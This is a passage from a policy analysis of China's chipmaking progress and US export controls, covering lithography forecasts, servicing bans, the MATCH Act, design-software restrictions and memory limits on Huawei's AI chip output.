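The published forecasts look further apart than they are, because they measure different things.

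| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government roadmap, 2015 | Domestic production before 2025 | Domestic production before 2030 |
| Financial Times, September 2025 | Mass production at 28 nm as early as 2027 | – |
| Reuters, December 2025 | – | First working chips in 2028 (official target) or 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
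| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in 2032–2038 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm in 2037–2044 |
| The bank UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases one set of dates on ASML's history. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML needed eight more years to build the NXT:1980i, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would have a comparable machine in 2033 and begin 7 nm production with its own machines in 2036. A second method uses the 30 years that the world's chip industry took to get from the first DUV research machine, in 1988, to 7 nm production. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and a similar calculation from SMEE's first krypton fluoride machine gives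 2038.

UBS appears more optimistic, but it may be forecasting a less advanced machine. It compares China's current position with ASML's in about 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i five years later, so a range of two to five years fits a machine for 28 nm chips. ASML took 11 years from 2004 to reach the NXT:1980i. At that pace, China would have an equivalent in 2037, close to the end of AI Futures Project's range.

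ASML is only one example, and China does not have to repeat every step ASML took. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can learn from former ASML staff and by taking apart ASML machines, and have far more state money than ASML had. AI Futures Project adds that AI could speed up software and simulation work, and considers this a large source of uncertainty. Yuliangsheng reached a trial at SMIC about three years after it was founded, which makes forecasts based on SMEE's slow progress look too cautious.

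Testing in fabs is harder to speed up. Engineers must run many wafers to learn why a machine drifts or breaks down, and SMIC's low yields make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a fault. China's lithography machines seem most likely to reach volume use at 28 nm around 2030 and at 7 nm in the first half of the 2030s. In a February 2026 journal article, Chinese industry leaders proposed a trial run of an all-Chinese 7 nm line under the five-year plan that ends in 2030. If China meets that target, large-scale production would probably follow a few years later.

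### Would ASML's sales keep Chinese rivals out?

The engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein rejects predictions that China will make the restricted immersion machines by 2030. The engineer argues that good technology is not enough to win lithography customers, and that the company that controls the machine's specification controls who can enter the market. If Nikon cannot win customers at advanced fabs with machines the engineer rates as highly as ASML's, Aishengna has little chance as long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML. A ban on ASML's sales to China would remove Aishengna's strongest competitor. The engineer fears a servicing ban even more, because it would let Aishengna study ASML's machines in China.

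Nikon's sales support the claim that it has been shut out. In 2024 it had 1.3% of the immersion market and ASML had 98.7%. Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese buyers bought about 90 from ASML in 2024, when they were stockpiling and had good reason to look for other sellers. However, Japanese export licensing may have limited Nikon's sales, and sales alone cannot show that its machines are as good as ASML's.

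AI Futures Project describes how such a barrier could work. A new machine improves when a fab runs it on real wafers, but the fab loses output while the toolmaker fixes the faults. As long as the fab can buy a better machine from ASML, it has no commercial reason to accept that loss, so the new toolmaker gets few wafers to learn from and stays behind. This matches SMEE's experience. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fabs.

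But Nikon had to persuade companies that were free to choose, whereas Beijing can order Chinese chipmakers to help Aishengna. The current purchasing rule doesn't force them to buy Chinese lithography machines, because it covers equipment as a whole. Lithography accounts for nearly 25% of world spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei. A fab with that mix could buy all its lithography machines from ASML and still reach 50% if two-thirds of its other equipment were Chinese. To reach 70%, Beijing's 2027 target for mature nodes, it would need Chinese suppliers for 93% of its other equipment. The target would therefore put much more pressure on fabs to accept Chinese lithography machines.

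ASML's presence has not discouraged the Chinese government from investing either. The government set up Aishengna in 2023, while Chinese companies were buying record numbers of ASML machines. In CSIS's paper on the equipment industry, Gregory Allen argues that no change in US policy would persuade Beijing to give up. He compares this to selling China nuclear submarines, which it would buy and copy as fast as it could while still funding its own shipyards.

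Allen's evidence is stronger on why China wants its own machines than on when fabs start buying them. The 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020 and to make immersion machines before 2025. They missed both goals. According to a later CSIS analysis, progress was slow before 2021 because customer demand was weak, and the domestic share surged only after the controls.

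The data for individual machines suggest that both industrial policy and export controls mattered. China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% to almost 11% in the year after the October 2022 controls. Chinese fabs also bought more equipment overall at that time, but not enough to explain a sevenfold increase. State funding had already produced a capable supplier, Hwatsing, and the controls probably gave fabs a reason to buy from it. In lithography, where the controls began earliest, China's world share hardly changed between 2019 and 2024 because no Chinese company had a good enough machine.

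A ban on immersion sales would therefore help Aishengna most if its machines were already close to good enough. They are not today, and Chinese fabs could rely on their existing ASML machines for years. @lithos_graphein is probably right that continued sales slow Aishengna down, because Aishengna learns less when its machines process fewer wafers. But each ASML machine sold immediately adds to China's chipmaking capacity, while the delay to Aishengna is uncertain and depends on Beijing letting fabs prefer ASML. The best evidence will come in 2027. If SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT put large numbers of Aishengna machines into production while they can still buy from ASML, the comparison with Nikon will have proved wrong.

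## Would cutting off servicing, spare parts and components disable tools already in China?

A servicing ban would probably reduce output at China's advanced fabs within a year or two, but is unlikely to stop production. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's machines in China are Chinese and would stay. Lasers, lenses and other specialised parts would be harder to replace. The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, would originally have required the US government to refuse licences for servicing at the main Chinese chipmakers. Negotiators have reportedly dropped this requirement, so the Act's effect would depend on how many licences the administration grants.

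### What servicing involves

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The main servicing tasks differ in how much they depend on the toolmaker.

| Task | Why a lithography machine needs it | What a fab would need without ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled maintenance | Seals, filters and moving parts wear out | Trained engineers and ordinary parts |
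| Light source replacement | The laser uses up its gas and its parts wear | Lasers from ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton or a Chinese maker |
| Optics replacement | Ultraviolet light slowly damages lenses and coatings | Lenses as good as those Zeiss makes |
| Recalibration | Heat, vibration and wear shift the alignment | ASML's test procedures, or good copies of them |
| Software updates and remote diagnosis | Engineers use machine data to trace faults | Access to ASML's software |

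A machine can become useless for AI chips long before it breaks down. SMIC's 7 nm process needs several exposures to line up within a few nanometres. A poorly calibrated machine could still print the coarser layers, or make older chips, but it would ruin the finest layers. SMIC could respond by reserving its most accurate machines for those layers.

Chinese fabs may run short of spare parts before they run short of servicing skills. ASML's *Customer support* page says the company fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours and stores parts close to its customers. A fab that can rely on next-day delivery has little reason to keep many parts of its own, so a sudden cut-off would do more damage than one announced months ahead.

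ASML has apparently never said how fast its machines degrade without service. Some experts think all the machines would be inoperable within a year, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* raised a similar possibility when a Dutch ban seemed likely, but ASML still services machines there, so the prediction is untested. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". None of these estimates gives a failure rate for any particular part.

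### What happened after American engineers left

The closest thing to a test came in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their staff from advanced Chinese fabs to comply with the new rule on US persons. The three largest chipmakers kept producing:

- SMIC has since brought two newer 7 nm-class processes into production, and its fabs are almost full.
- YMTC, which had relied heavily on American equipment, is still making flash memory four years later.
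- CXMT expanded, but its case reveals the least, because it could keep buying many American tools.

YMTC's experience is the best evidence that a fab can keep running without its toolmakers' engineers, but it mostly concerns etching, deposition and inspection machines. When an American etching machine wears out, a fab can buy a new one from Tokyo Electron or AMEC. It has no such option for an immersion lithography machine. ASML also never stopped servicing those machines, because its non-American engineers could continue the work.

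The withdrawal may have done more to slow expansion. SMIC's advanced capacity grew only a little between 2020 and 2024, though it is hard to separate the effect of missing engineers from that of missing machines. Fujian Jinhua's shutdown in 2018 also came while its fab was starting up. Installing and tuning new machines takes more help from the toolmaker than running them does, so a servicing ban would probably hurt new production lines most.

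### Who could keep the machines running

ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers in China and give some of the work to Chinese subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects that if the companies left, fabs would hire these people at higher salaries. Fabs would find it harder to replace the specialists ASML sends from abroad for some jobs.

ASML is allowed to provide basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that significantly improve a machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Chinese fabs have been getting such upgrades from independent firms. A firm that can make an ASML machine more accurate can probably handle much of the routine maintenance too.

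Fabs could buy lasers from the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser, although ChinaTalk gives no evidence of how well these work in ASML's machines. Unauthorised suppliers also copy parts from leaked designs, which is easier for a simple mechanical part than for a lens that must be accurate to a few nanometres.

It is unclear how many spare parts Chinese fabs have in stock. A supply-chain source described warehouses full of components as early as 2023. In September 2026 a claim circulated that Chinese chipmakers had a three-year buffer against sanctions, but the figure means little without knowing how much of the buffer is extra machines, which would let fabs expand, and how much is parts such as lasers, which would keep existing machines running.

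China could take parts from some of its machines to repair others. It has received about 343 immersion lithography machines, and only about ten are needed to make Huawei's AI chips for 2026. The table shows how many machines would be left if a fixed share failed permanently each year, using illustrative failure rates.

| Machines lost each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
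|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 274 | 220 | 176 | 112 |
| 50% | 172 | 86 | 43 | 11 |
| 80% | 69 | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Even if half the fleet failed every year, China could in principle make Huawei's current number of AI chips for about five years. Fabs could do better by repairing machines with parts from broken ones.

Moving machines between fabs would be hard in practice, because they belong to many companies and ASML would no longer reinstall and recalibrate them. Memory makers also need immersion machines, so breakdowns could reduce the supply of HBM even if SMIC kept its own machines running. Most of the loss would probably fall on ordinary chips, because Beijing would protect AI chips first.

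The experts' forecast of a complete shutdown within a year therefore seems to underestimate what Chinese engineers can do. ChinaTalk also expects the fabs to keep running, but says that if the immersion machines did fail, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years because no Chinese machine could replace them.

### Cutting off components for Chinese toolmakers

Naura and other Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. American companies now need licences to sell to them, but Japanese and European suppliers remain largely free to do so. Controls on components would slow China's efforts to replace ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines.

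U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the MATCH Act that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June, lists components that the government must consider controlling:

- electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with an electric charge
- radio-frequency power generators and impedance matching networks, which feed power to the plasma in etching and deposition machines
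- deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics, which go into lithography machines

If officials leave one of these off the control list, they have to tell Congress why and certify that they have no information suggesting it belongs there.

The bill would also treat every factory of a Chinese toolmaker like an advanced fab and block foreign sales to it. This goes much further than a list of parts because it would cover ordinary pumps and valves, which have many suppliers and are easy for a trading company to resell.

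Lithography parts are a better target. Delays at suppliers have already held back Aishengna's immersion machines, and China's EUV prototype still lacks good enough mirrors. Only a few companies make such parts, so German and Japanese export controls could block much of the supply. These controls would also restrict repairs, since a new laser can go into either an old ASML machine or a new Aishengna one.

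The drawback is that Chinese toolmakers would have to buy from Chinese parts makers, which would then improve faster. This matters less for lenses and light sources, where Beijing is already funding domestic replacements, than for ordinary parts that Chinese firms would otherwise keep buying abroad.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act aims to make allied controls as strict as American ones. A bipartisan group of senators, including Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chuck Schumer, introduced U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April. The House and Senate texts follow the same steps:

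1. US officials list the "chokepoint" tools and parts that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient numbers, and the Chinese facilities to restrict.
2. They ask the governments of allied supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls.
3. At a deadline, they tell Congress which countries have done so.
4. The Commerce Department extends US controls to products and servicing from the other countries.
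5. If a country later adopts equivalent controls, the department can lift the US ones. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its own.

The June House text says that a country can weaken its controls through the way it grants licences. This could affect the Netherlands, which seems to have approved many sales of the NXT:1980i in 2025.

The Commerce Department could claim authority over practically any machine because of its American content or the chips inside it. It could also act indirectly by restricting how companies use essential components. For example, many ASML machines use light sources from Cymer, which is based in California, and the US could forbid the use of those light sources in machines bound for China.

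The June House text differs from the Senate text on several important points, although ChinaTalk calls the two chambers' texts identical in substance.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing | Licence required; applications to be refused | Licence required; no policy of refusal |
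| Chipmakers covered | Advanced Chinese fabs; all facilities of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and of firms linked to them | Advanced fabs; facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if US controls already apply |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| When a tool counts as replaceable | China can meet 75% of demand with tools that leading foreign chipmakers would accept | China makes comparable tools in high volume |
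| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own and operate, such as SK hynix's memory fab in Wuxi. Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the Senate bill would prohibit selling or servicing chokepoint equipment anywhere in China.

The Senate's definition of linked firms is very broad. It includes companies under common ownership, so it would have covered SwaySure and PST, the two chipmakers that shared an owner with the listed firm PXW. It also includes any company that has a joint research agreement with a covered firm, which could restrict a car-chip maker that runs a small project with SMIC.

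The 75% test would keep controls on most equipment for now. Chinese companies supplied only about 30–40% of the etching machines that Chinese fabs bought in 2025. The test also depends on whether chipmakers outside China would willingly use the Chinese tool in place of the market leader's, which is a much higher standard than whether SMIC can make do with it.

The House softened its text in stages. The March version of the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had a 150-day deadline and a policy of refusing servicing licences. In April, a committee substitute (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gave officials 90 days to identify the equipment and facilities, compared with 60 in the Senate bill. By June, the House text had a longer deadline and no policy of refusal.

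In July, all three chip measures went into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to a report shared by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In early December, Faisal reported that negotiators had settled on 150 days for allies and softened the servicing rules. ASML and similar companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so the exact licensing policy was still unknown.

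The Senate's "ban" was also a licence requirement, but with instructions to refuse every application. Under the compromise, the administration could still refuse them all, approve most or treat fabs differently. ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to enforce the bill no further than it has to. Future administrations could change the policy without asking Congress.

The June House text might even help some Chinese fabs. It requires American and allied governments to judge servicing applications by the same standard but does not specify how strict that standard must be. If the Netherlands refused to tighten its policy and Washington matched that policy, Lam and KLA could return to fabs they left in 2022.

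The deadline gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. If they kept buying immersion machines at the estimated 2025 rate of 89 a year, they would get about 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. They could also order lasers and other spare parts, which cost much less than the roughly $90 million ASML charges for an immersion machine, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Both texts require officials to report on steps against stockpiling only if they want to extend the deadline. To prevent a rush, allies would have to limit sales of machines and parts from the day the bill became law.

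### The Dutch response

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that measures like these are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. He called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

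The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of some allied companies' income. The share must be lower for ASML in 2026, since it expects all its business in China to make up about 20% of sales. A softer rule on servicing would let ASML keep earning money from machines it has already sold, which may make the bill easier for the Dutch government to accept.

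The US has tried to force European companies to follow its sanctions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, this time is different because Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and because the chip controls threaten company profits rather than Europe's energy supply.

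If the US and Dutch governments gave ASML opposite orders, it could not easily defy the US because it depends on American components, but the Dutch government could penalize it for obeying. How that conflict was resolved would matter more than any written promise, because ASML and the Dutch authorities know far more than BIS does about which machines need service and where they are.

Beijing might also retaliate. When the three chip measures moved into the defence bill in July, it called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk mentions restrictions on rare earths as one possible response, but suggests that China may react less strongly to action by Congress than by the president, since Trump could say he had no choice.

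### What abandoned machines could teach Chinese toolmakers

The lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein thinks a servicing ban would give China the technology it most needs. The engineer estimates that China operates about 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, Aishengna could take over their maintenance and disassemble them piece by piece.

The machines' data worries the engineer more. Each machine constantly records how it is working, and ASML uses these records, which the fabs cannot see, to improve its designs. Aishengna could use the data to learn how hundreds of machines behave on real production lines, instead of spending years learning the same things from a few machines of its own. On this view, a servicing ban would eventually make export controls on lithography irrelevant.

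The warning about taking machines apart is less convincing, because China has more than 300 machines and could already take one or two apart. Copying ASML's designs has already helped it build an EUV prototype, and seeing how a lens fits into a machine doesn't teach a company how to make the lens. A service contract for the whole fleet would give Aishengna something new, though, because its engineers would learn which parts fail and why, and fabs would have to work closely with them.

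It is unclear whether Aishengna could read the data. ASML might be able to lock or delete some of it before leaving, and Chinese engineers would have to interpret the rest without ASML's software. But ASML's former staff in China could help them, and the data would stay useful for years.

The loss of output could be much larger than anything Aishengna gains in the short term. Suppose a ban disabled half of China's 343 immersion machines. If Aishengna's machines ran at a third of the speed of ASML's, China would need about 515 of them to replace the lost output. Aishengna planned to make 20 in 2027. Even if the data helped it make 200 a year, making 515 would take more than two and a half years.

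But if Chinese engineers kept 90% of the fleet running, about 100 of Aishengna's machines would make up the loss. China would keep most of its output and still get the data. The objection is therefore strongest if the ban fails to disable the machines, and experience since 2022 suggests that this is quite possible.

The long-term harm from a ban depends on how soon China would make good immersion machines anyway. If ASML can keep Chinese rivals out by continuing to sell some models, as the engineer believes, giving up its secrets would be a very large loss. The loss would be smaller if UBS is right that China will make immersion machines in volume within two to five years, because a ban would then only bring that date forward.

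A selective policy would reduce the risk but not remove it. BIS could block servicing at the fabs that make Huawei's AI chips and allow it at fabs making ordinary chips. ASML would keep its staff and its control of the data at most of the fleet, and would remain the obvious supplier for those fabs. But parts and engineers could move from the permitted fabs to the restricted ones, as the machines probably have. ASML could limit this by requiring fabs to return each worn part before it delivers a replacement, and by checking the machine data for signs that a fab has started making advanced chips.

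## Does design software still give any leverage?

Design software gives Washington a quick way to hurt Chinese chip companies, but cutting it off would do little to limit Huawei's AI chips. In May 2025 the US government stopped most sales to China within a week and without asking any ally, then lifted the restriction that July as part of a trade deal. Huawei had lost legal access years earlier but kept designing 7 nm chips. A longer cut-off would mostly hurt other Chinese companies, many of which design ordinary chips.

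### What the software does

Nobody draws billions of transistors by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and software turns the description into a layout:

1. Engineers write code that sets out how data moves between the chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock. They call this description the register transfer level (RTL).
2. Simulation software runs the code to find mistakes in the logic.
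3. Synthesis software converts the code into a network of logic gates, using a library of ready-made cells for the chosen fab.
4. Placement software gives every cell a position, and routing software connects the cells with wires.
5. Checking software tests whether signals arrive on time, whether the layout matches the intended circuit, and whether every shape obeys the fab's rules on width and spacing.
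6. The software saves the layout in a standard format such as GDSII, which the fab uses to make its masks.

The full chip design process has more than 40 steps, according to the CSIS report *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025). Only a few companies, led by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell tools for all of them.

From synthesis onwards, the software relies on a process design kit, a set of files in which the fab describes its transistors, cells and layout rules. Suppose a chip's clock ticks two billion times a second, so a signal has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to pass through a chain of gates. If the kit gives a delay of 20 picoseconds per gate, the software calculates 480 picoseconds for a chain of 24 gates, and the chain passes the timing check. But if each gate actually takes 22 picoseconds, the signal needs 528 and the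 finished chip fails at that speed.

A fab keeps adjusting a new process and updates its process design kit to match. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, estimate that these kits change about once a month. A fab such as TSMC generally supports only the latest version, and each update checks the customer's software licence. Anyone using a pirated copy would have to crack it again after each update, and TSMC would probably notice. Older processes change less often. Richardson and Aarne think individual pirates can manage designs down to 28 nm, and that a company with Huawei's resources might go further. Their estimates are rough because they rest on claims by a handful of Chinese writers.

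These obstacles matter much less when the fab is SMIC, which has little reason to turn Huawei away for using unlicensed software. SMIC's 7 nm-class processes have also changed slowly and are broadly similar to the one TSMC used in 2018, so American software from that period could handle them.

### The control on gate-all-around software

Chips at about 3 nm and below need gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) requires a licence for software that is "specially designed" to develop chips with these transistors and that either takes a design from RTL to GDSII or optimises power or timing. The requirement took effect on 14 October 2022, 60 days after the rule's publication.

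BIS admitted that it can be difficult to tell whether a program is specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, and asked the industry which features mattered. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens complained that the definition was unclear. The three companies then removed the gate-all-around features and kept selling the rest to Chinese customers. Richardson and Aarne describe this as exploiting a loophole, but it looks more like compliance, since those features were what BIS wanted to withhold.

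The control on software for designing gate-all-around chips has had little practical effect so far because SMIC's newest process still uses the older fin structure. It mainly affects Chinese companies that want a foreign fab to make a gate-all-around chip, such as one for a phone. It could matter more if SMIC tries to adopt gate-all-around, because the Chinese software maker Empyrean claims to support designs only down to 7 nm.

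In December 2024 BIS restricted software that is closer to what SMIC and Huawei need now. The rule covers programs for multi-patterning, simulating manufacturing processes, and designing multi-die packages. Exporters need a licence if they know a customer in China will use the software for advanced chips. BIS also controls software keys in the same way as the programs they unlock. A restricted customer therefore can't lawfully get a new key without a licence, even if it already has the software.

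These restrictions may become more important as Huawei changes its designs. Old software can lay out a single 7 nm die, but Huawei's LogicFolding chips will probably need newer tools that can plan both layers of logic together and predict how they heat up.

### Five weeks without Synopsys

The licence requirement of May 2025 was much broader. BIS imposed it through private letters, which Cadence received on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Cadence's letter covered design software and technology in two export categories if a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user in any country, according to Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025).

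Synopsys concluded that it had to stop selling its products and services in China. In an internal letter reported by Taipei Times (2025), it told staff there to halt deliveries and refuse new orders. It also closed its online support portal to Chinese customers. The restrictions also covered people in China working for Synopsys's foreign customers. Cadence and Siemens must have withdrawn products too, because both spoke in July of restoring access (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025).

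Customers lost new licences, updates and technical help, but there were no reports that software already on their computers stopped working. A company at the start of a year-long project could probably have worked around the loss for five weeks, but one about to send its layout to TSMC would have had more trouble because it needed current process files and quick answers from the vendor.

The cut-off also hurt the vendors. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts on the day it received its letter (Synopsys 2025). Synopsys and Cadence each earned somewhat less than 20% of their revenue in China.

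Washington had imposed the requirement in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earth exports. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the two sides eventually made a deal in which Washington agreed to lift its curbs on design software, ethane and jet engines, and China agreed to approve rare earth exports to the United States. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) reports that talks in London in June did not immediately end the software ban. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July.

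The deal suggests that Beijing wanted the software back, but it doesn't show how much, because Washington lifted three restrictions together. The United States also gained little that was new. It believed that China's delays on rare earths had broken the spirit of a truce reached in Geneva that May, so the software ban helped restore an earlier bargain. Beijing also learned that Washington would drop a chip control in exchange for minerals, which gives it a reason to restrict them again.

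A second cut-off would probably achieve less than the one in 2025, when Chinese customers had little or no warning. They have since had good reason to sign longer licences, download every update they are entitled to and try Chinese tools. Design software is easy to stockpile, although the copies lose value as foreign fabs update their processes.

### Old licences, front companies and pirated copies

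Nobody has shown publicly how Huawei got the software to design its 7 nm processors, but it may have used software it already had. Reinsch and Junusova report that before the 2019 restrictions it bought many ten-year licences for software that supports designs down to 7 nm. If so, those licences will expire by about 2029. Richardson and Aarne's sources say contracts normally last one to three years, but also mention a rumour that Huawei signed a longer one just before the 2022 controls. They consider front companies the most common way for restricted Chinese firms to get the software, and piracy the least likely route for Huawei, because vendors could sue it in its foreign markets.

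A case against Cadence shows that design software can reach a restricted Chinese buyer with little smuggling. The United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. That day, Cadence's export control officer warned employees that sales to the university would need licences, but the company's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. University staff downloaded the software from Cadence's websites, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

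Cadence admitted to 56 violations committed between 2015 and 2020, involving products worth $45 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS fined the company $95 million in July 2025, almost ten years after the first violation and less than four weeks after lifting the ban on sales to ordinary customers.

Vendors could make such sales harder by running the software on their own servers and checking who logs in. Richardson and Aarne think this would work best for gate-all-around software, which has few users. An industry expert told them that determined customers for other software could still use false identities or intermediaries.

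The United States has more leverage over companies that need a foreign fab. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained in 2022 that the foreign direct product rule bars fabs worldwide from making restricted Chinese chips, even if the designer pirated the software or bought it before the controls. The paper also said China could get around this by designing chips with older pirated software and making them at home on older processes. Huawei has done much the same with SMIC, though it is unclear how Huawei got the software.

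A ban on design software gives the most leverage over companies that use TSMC's newest processes and need current tools. China had 3,243 chip design companies in 2022, and many make ordinary commercial products. The chip rules already make it hard for companies designing advanced AI chips to use TSMC, so a software ban would restrict them only a little more.

It is also unclear how much damage a software ban does by itself. Analysts have credited the software ban with crippling Huawei after 2019, but Huawei also lost American processors and TSMC's services. Richardson and Aarne pointed out, before the 2025 letters, that every earlier software control had come with hardware controls. The 2025 ban came closer to testing a software ban alone, but it ended too soon for any effect to show up in finished chips, and Washington restricted some chipmaking chemicals at the same time.

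### What Chinese suppliers can replace

Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for design software rose from about 6% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020 and 12.5% in 2022, and Beijing wanted it to reach 22% by 2025. Empyrean alone had 6% in 2024. Reinsch and Junusova put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at between 70% and just over 80%, down from about 90% a few years earlier. Chinese equipment makers have won a larger share of their home market than Chinese software suppliers have. The software figures predate the May 2025 ban, which probably sent some customers to Chinese suppliers.

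Claims that Chinese design software supports a given node can make it sound more complete than it is, because a tool may perform only one or two of the steps a designer needs at that node. Huawei says its own tools work at 14 nm and above, and Empyrean says its tools support designs down to 7 nm. But Richardson and Aarne found that Empyrean's complete set of tools was for 28 nm, a process TSMC introduced in 2011. A 2023 industry report cited by Reinsch and Junusova was more pessimistic, saying that Chinese tools covered about 70% of categories and did not yet form a complete chain.

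Companies can fill the gaps with older American programs or products from other countries. By one count, Chinese designers used software from 63 suppliers, of which 37 were Chinese and 14 American. The others included small firms in Germany, France, India and Japan, most of which sell tools for only part of the design process.

The Chinese industry is also small and divided. It spends about $270 million a year on research, compared with $4.6 billion worldwide, and its 4,500 specialists are spread over 82 companies, only seven of which employ more than 200 people. The American leaders filled gaps in their product ranges by buying other firms, as Synopsys did with Magma and Ansys. Chinese suppliers would probably have to combine similarly to offer a complete set of design tools. The state-owned China Electronics Corporation took control of Empyrean after BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List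 in December 2024, but it is uncertain whether state control will improve the company's products.

Chinese developers also need more help from Chinese fabs. A commentator quoted by Asia Times said SMIC had failed to give them its process design kits, and most Chinese designers know only foreign software. Beijing could order SMIC to share the kits. Getting thousands of engineers to trust new tools would take longer, because a mistake in the final checks can ruin a chip that cost many millions of dollars to design.

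Experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova doubt that China will have leading design software for at least another decade. An Empyrean representative compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers "to build rockets". Reinsch and Junusova argue that controls encourage Chinese competitors, and their report's funders include Applied Materials and SEMI ESDA, a trade group for design software companies. Their evidence that these competitors are still weak is more convincing because it does not help their argument. But China does not need leading software to keep making 7 nm AI chips.

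### AI-assisted design

In September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI agreed to build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for automating chip design. Synopsys is also looking for Chinese AI labs to help it make similar tools for customers in China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. A Synopsys executive says chip companies now need to complete a design in less than a year.

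If these tools work well, companies that rely on old copies will fall further behind. Software that depends on a model running on the vendor's servers is also harder to pirate and easier to switch off. But if Synopsys uses a Chinese model that runs in China, Washington could cut off only the Synopsys part of the product.

AI could also help Chinese suppliers write the programs they lack engineers for. IT之家 reports a widespread view that AI might displace traditional design software altogether, though Synopsys expects its revenue to grow by 15% in its 2027 financial year. A Chinese supplier that used AI to write its software would still need accurate process files from SMIC and enough finished chips to check the software's predictions against.

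## Which shortage limits China's AI chip output now?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output, and probably has been since 2025. Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by using slower memory in about half of its 2026 chips. It will probably make 1.2 to 1.5 million AI chips this year, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. The supply of advanced wafers from SMIC is the next limit, and it may be closer than the best-known forecasts imply.

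### How one shortage sets the total

A finished AI chip needs logic dies, memory stacks and a packaging line to join them. Spare dies are useless without memory, so the scarcest input sets the total:

chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The company's reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would be enough for 800,000 chips. If it had only 4 million stacks, a number chosen for illustration, it could finish 500,000 chips and would have 600,000 dies left over. The table changes one input at a time and assumes that packaging firms can handle a million chips.

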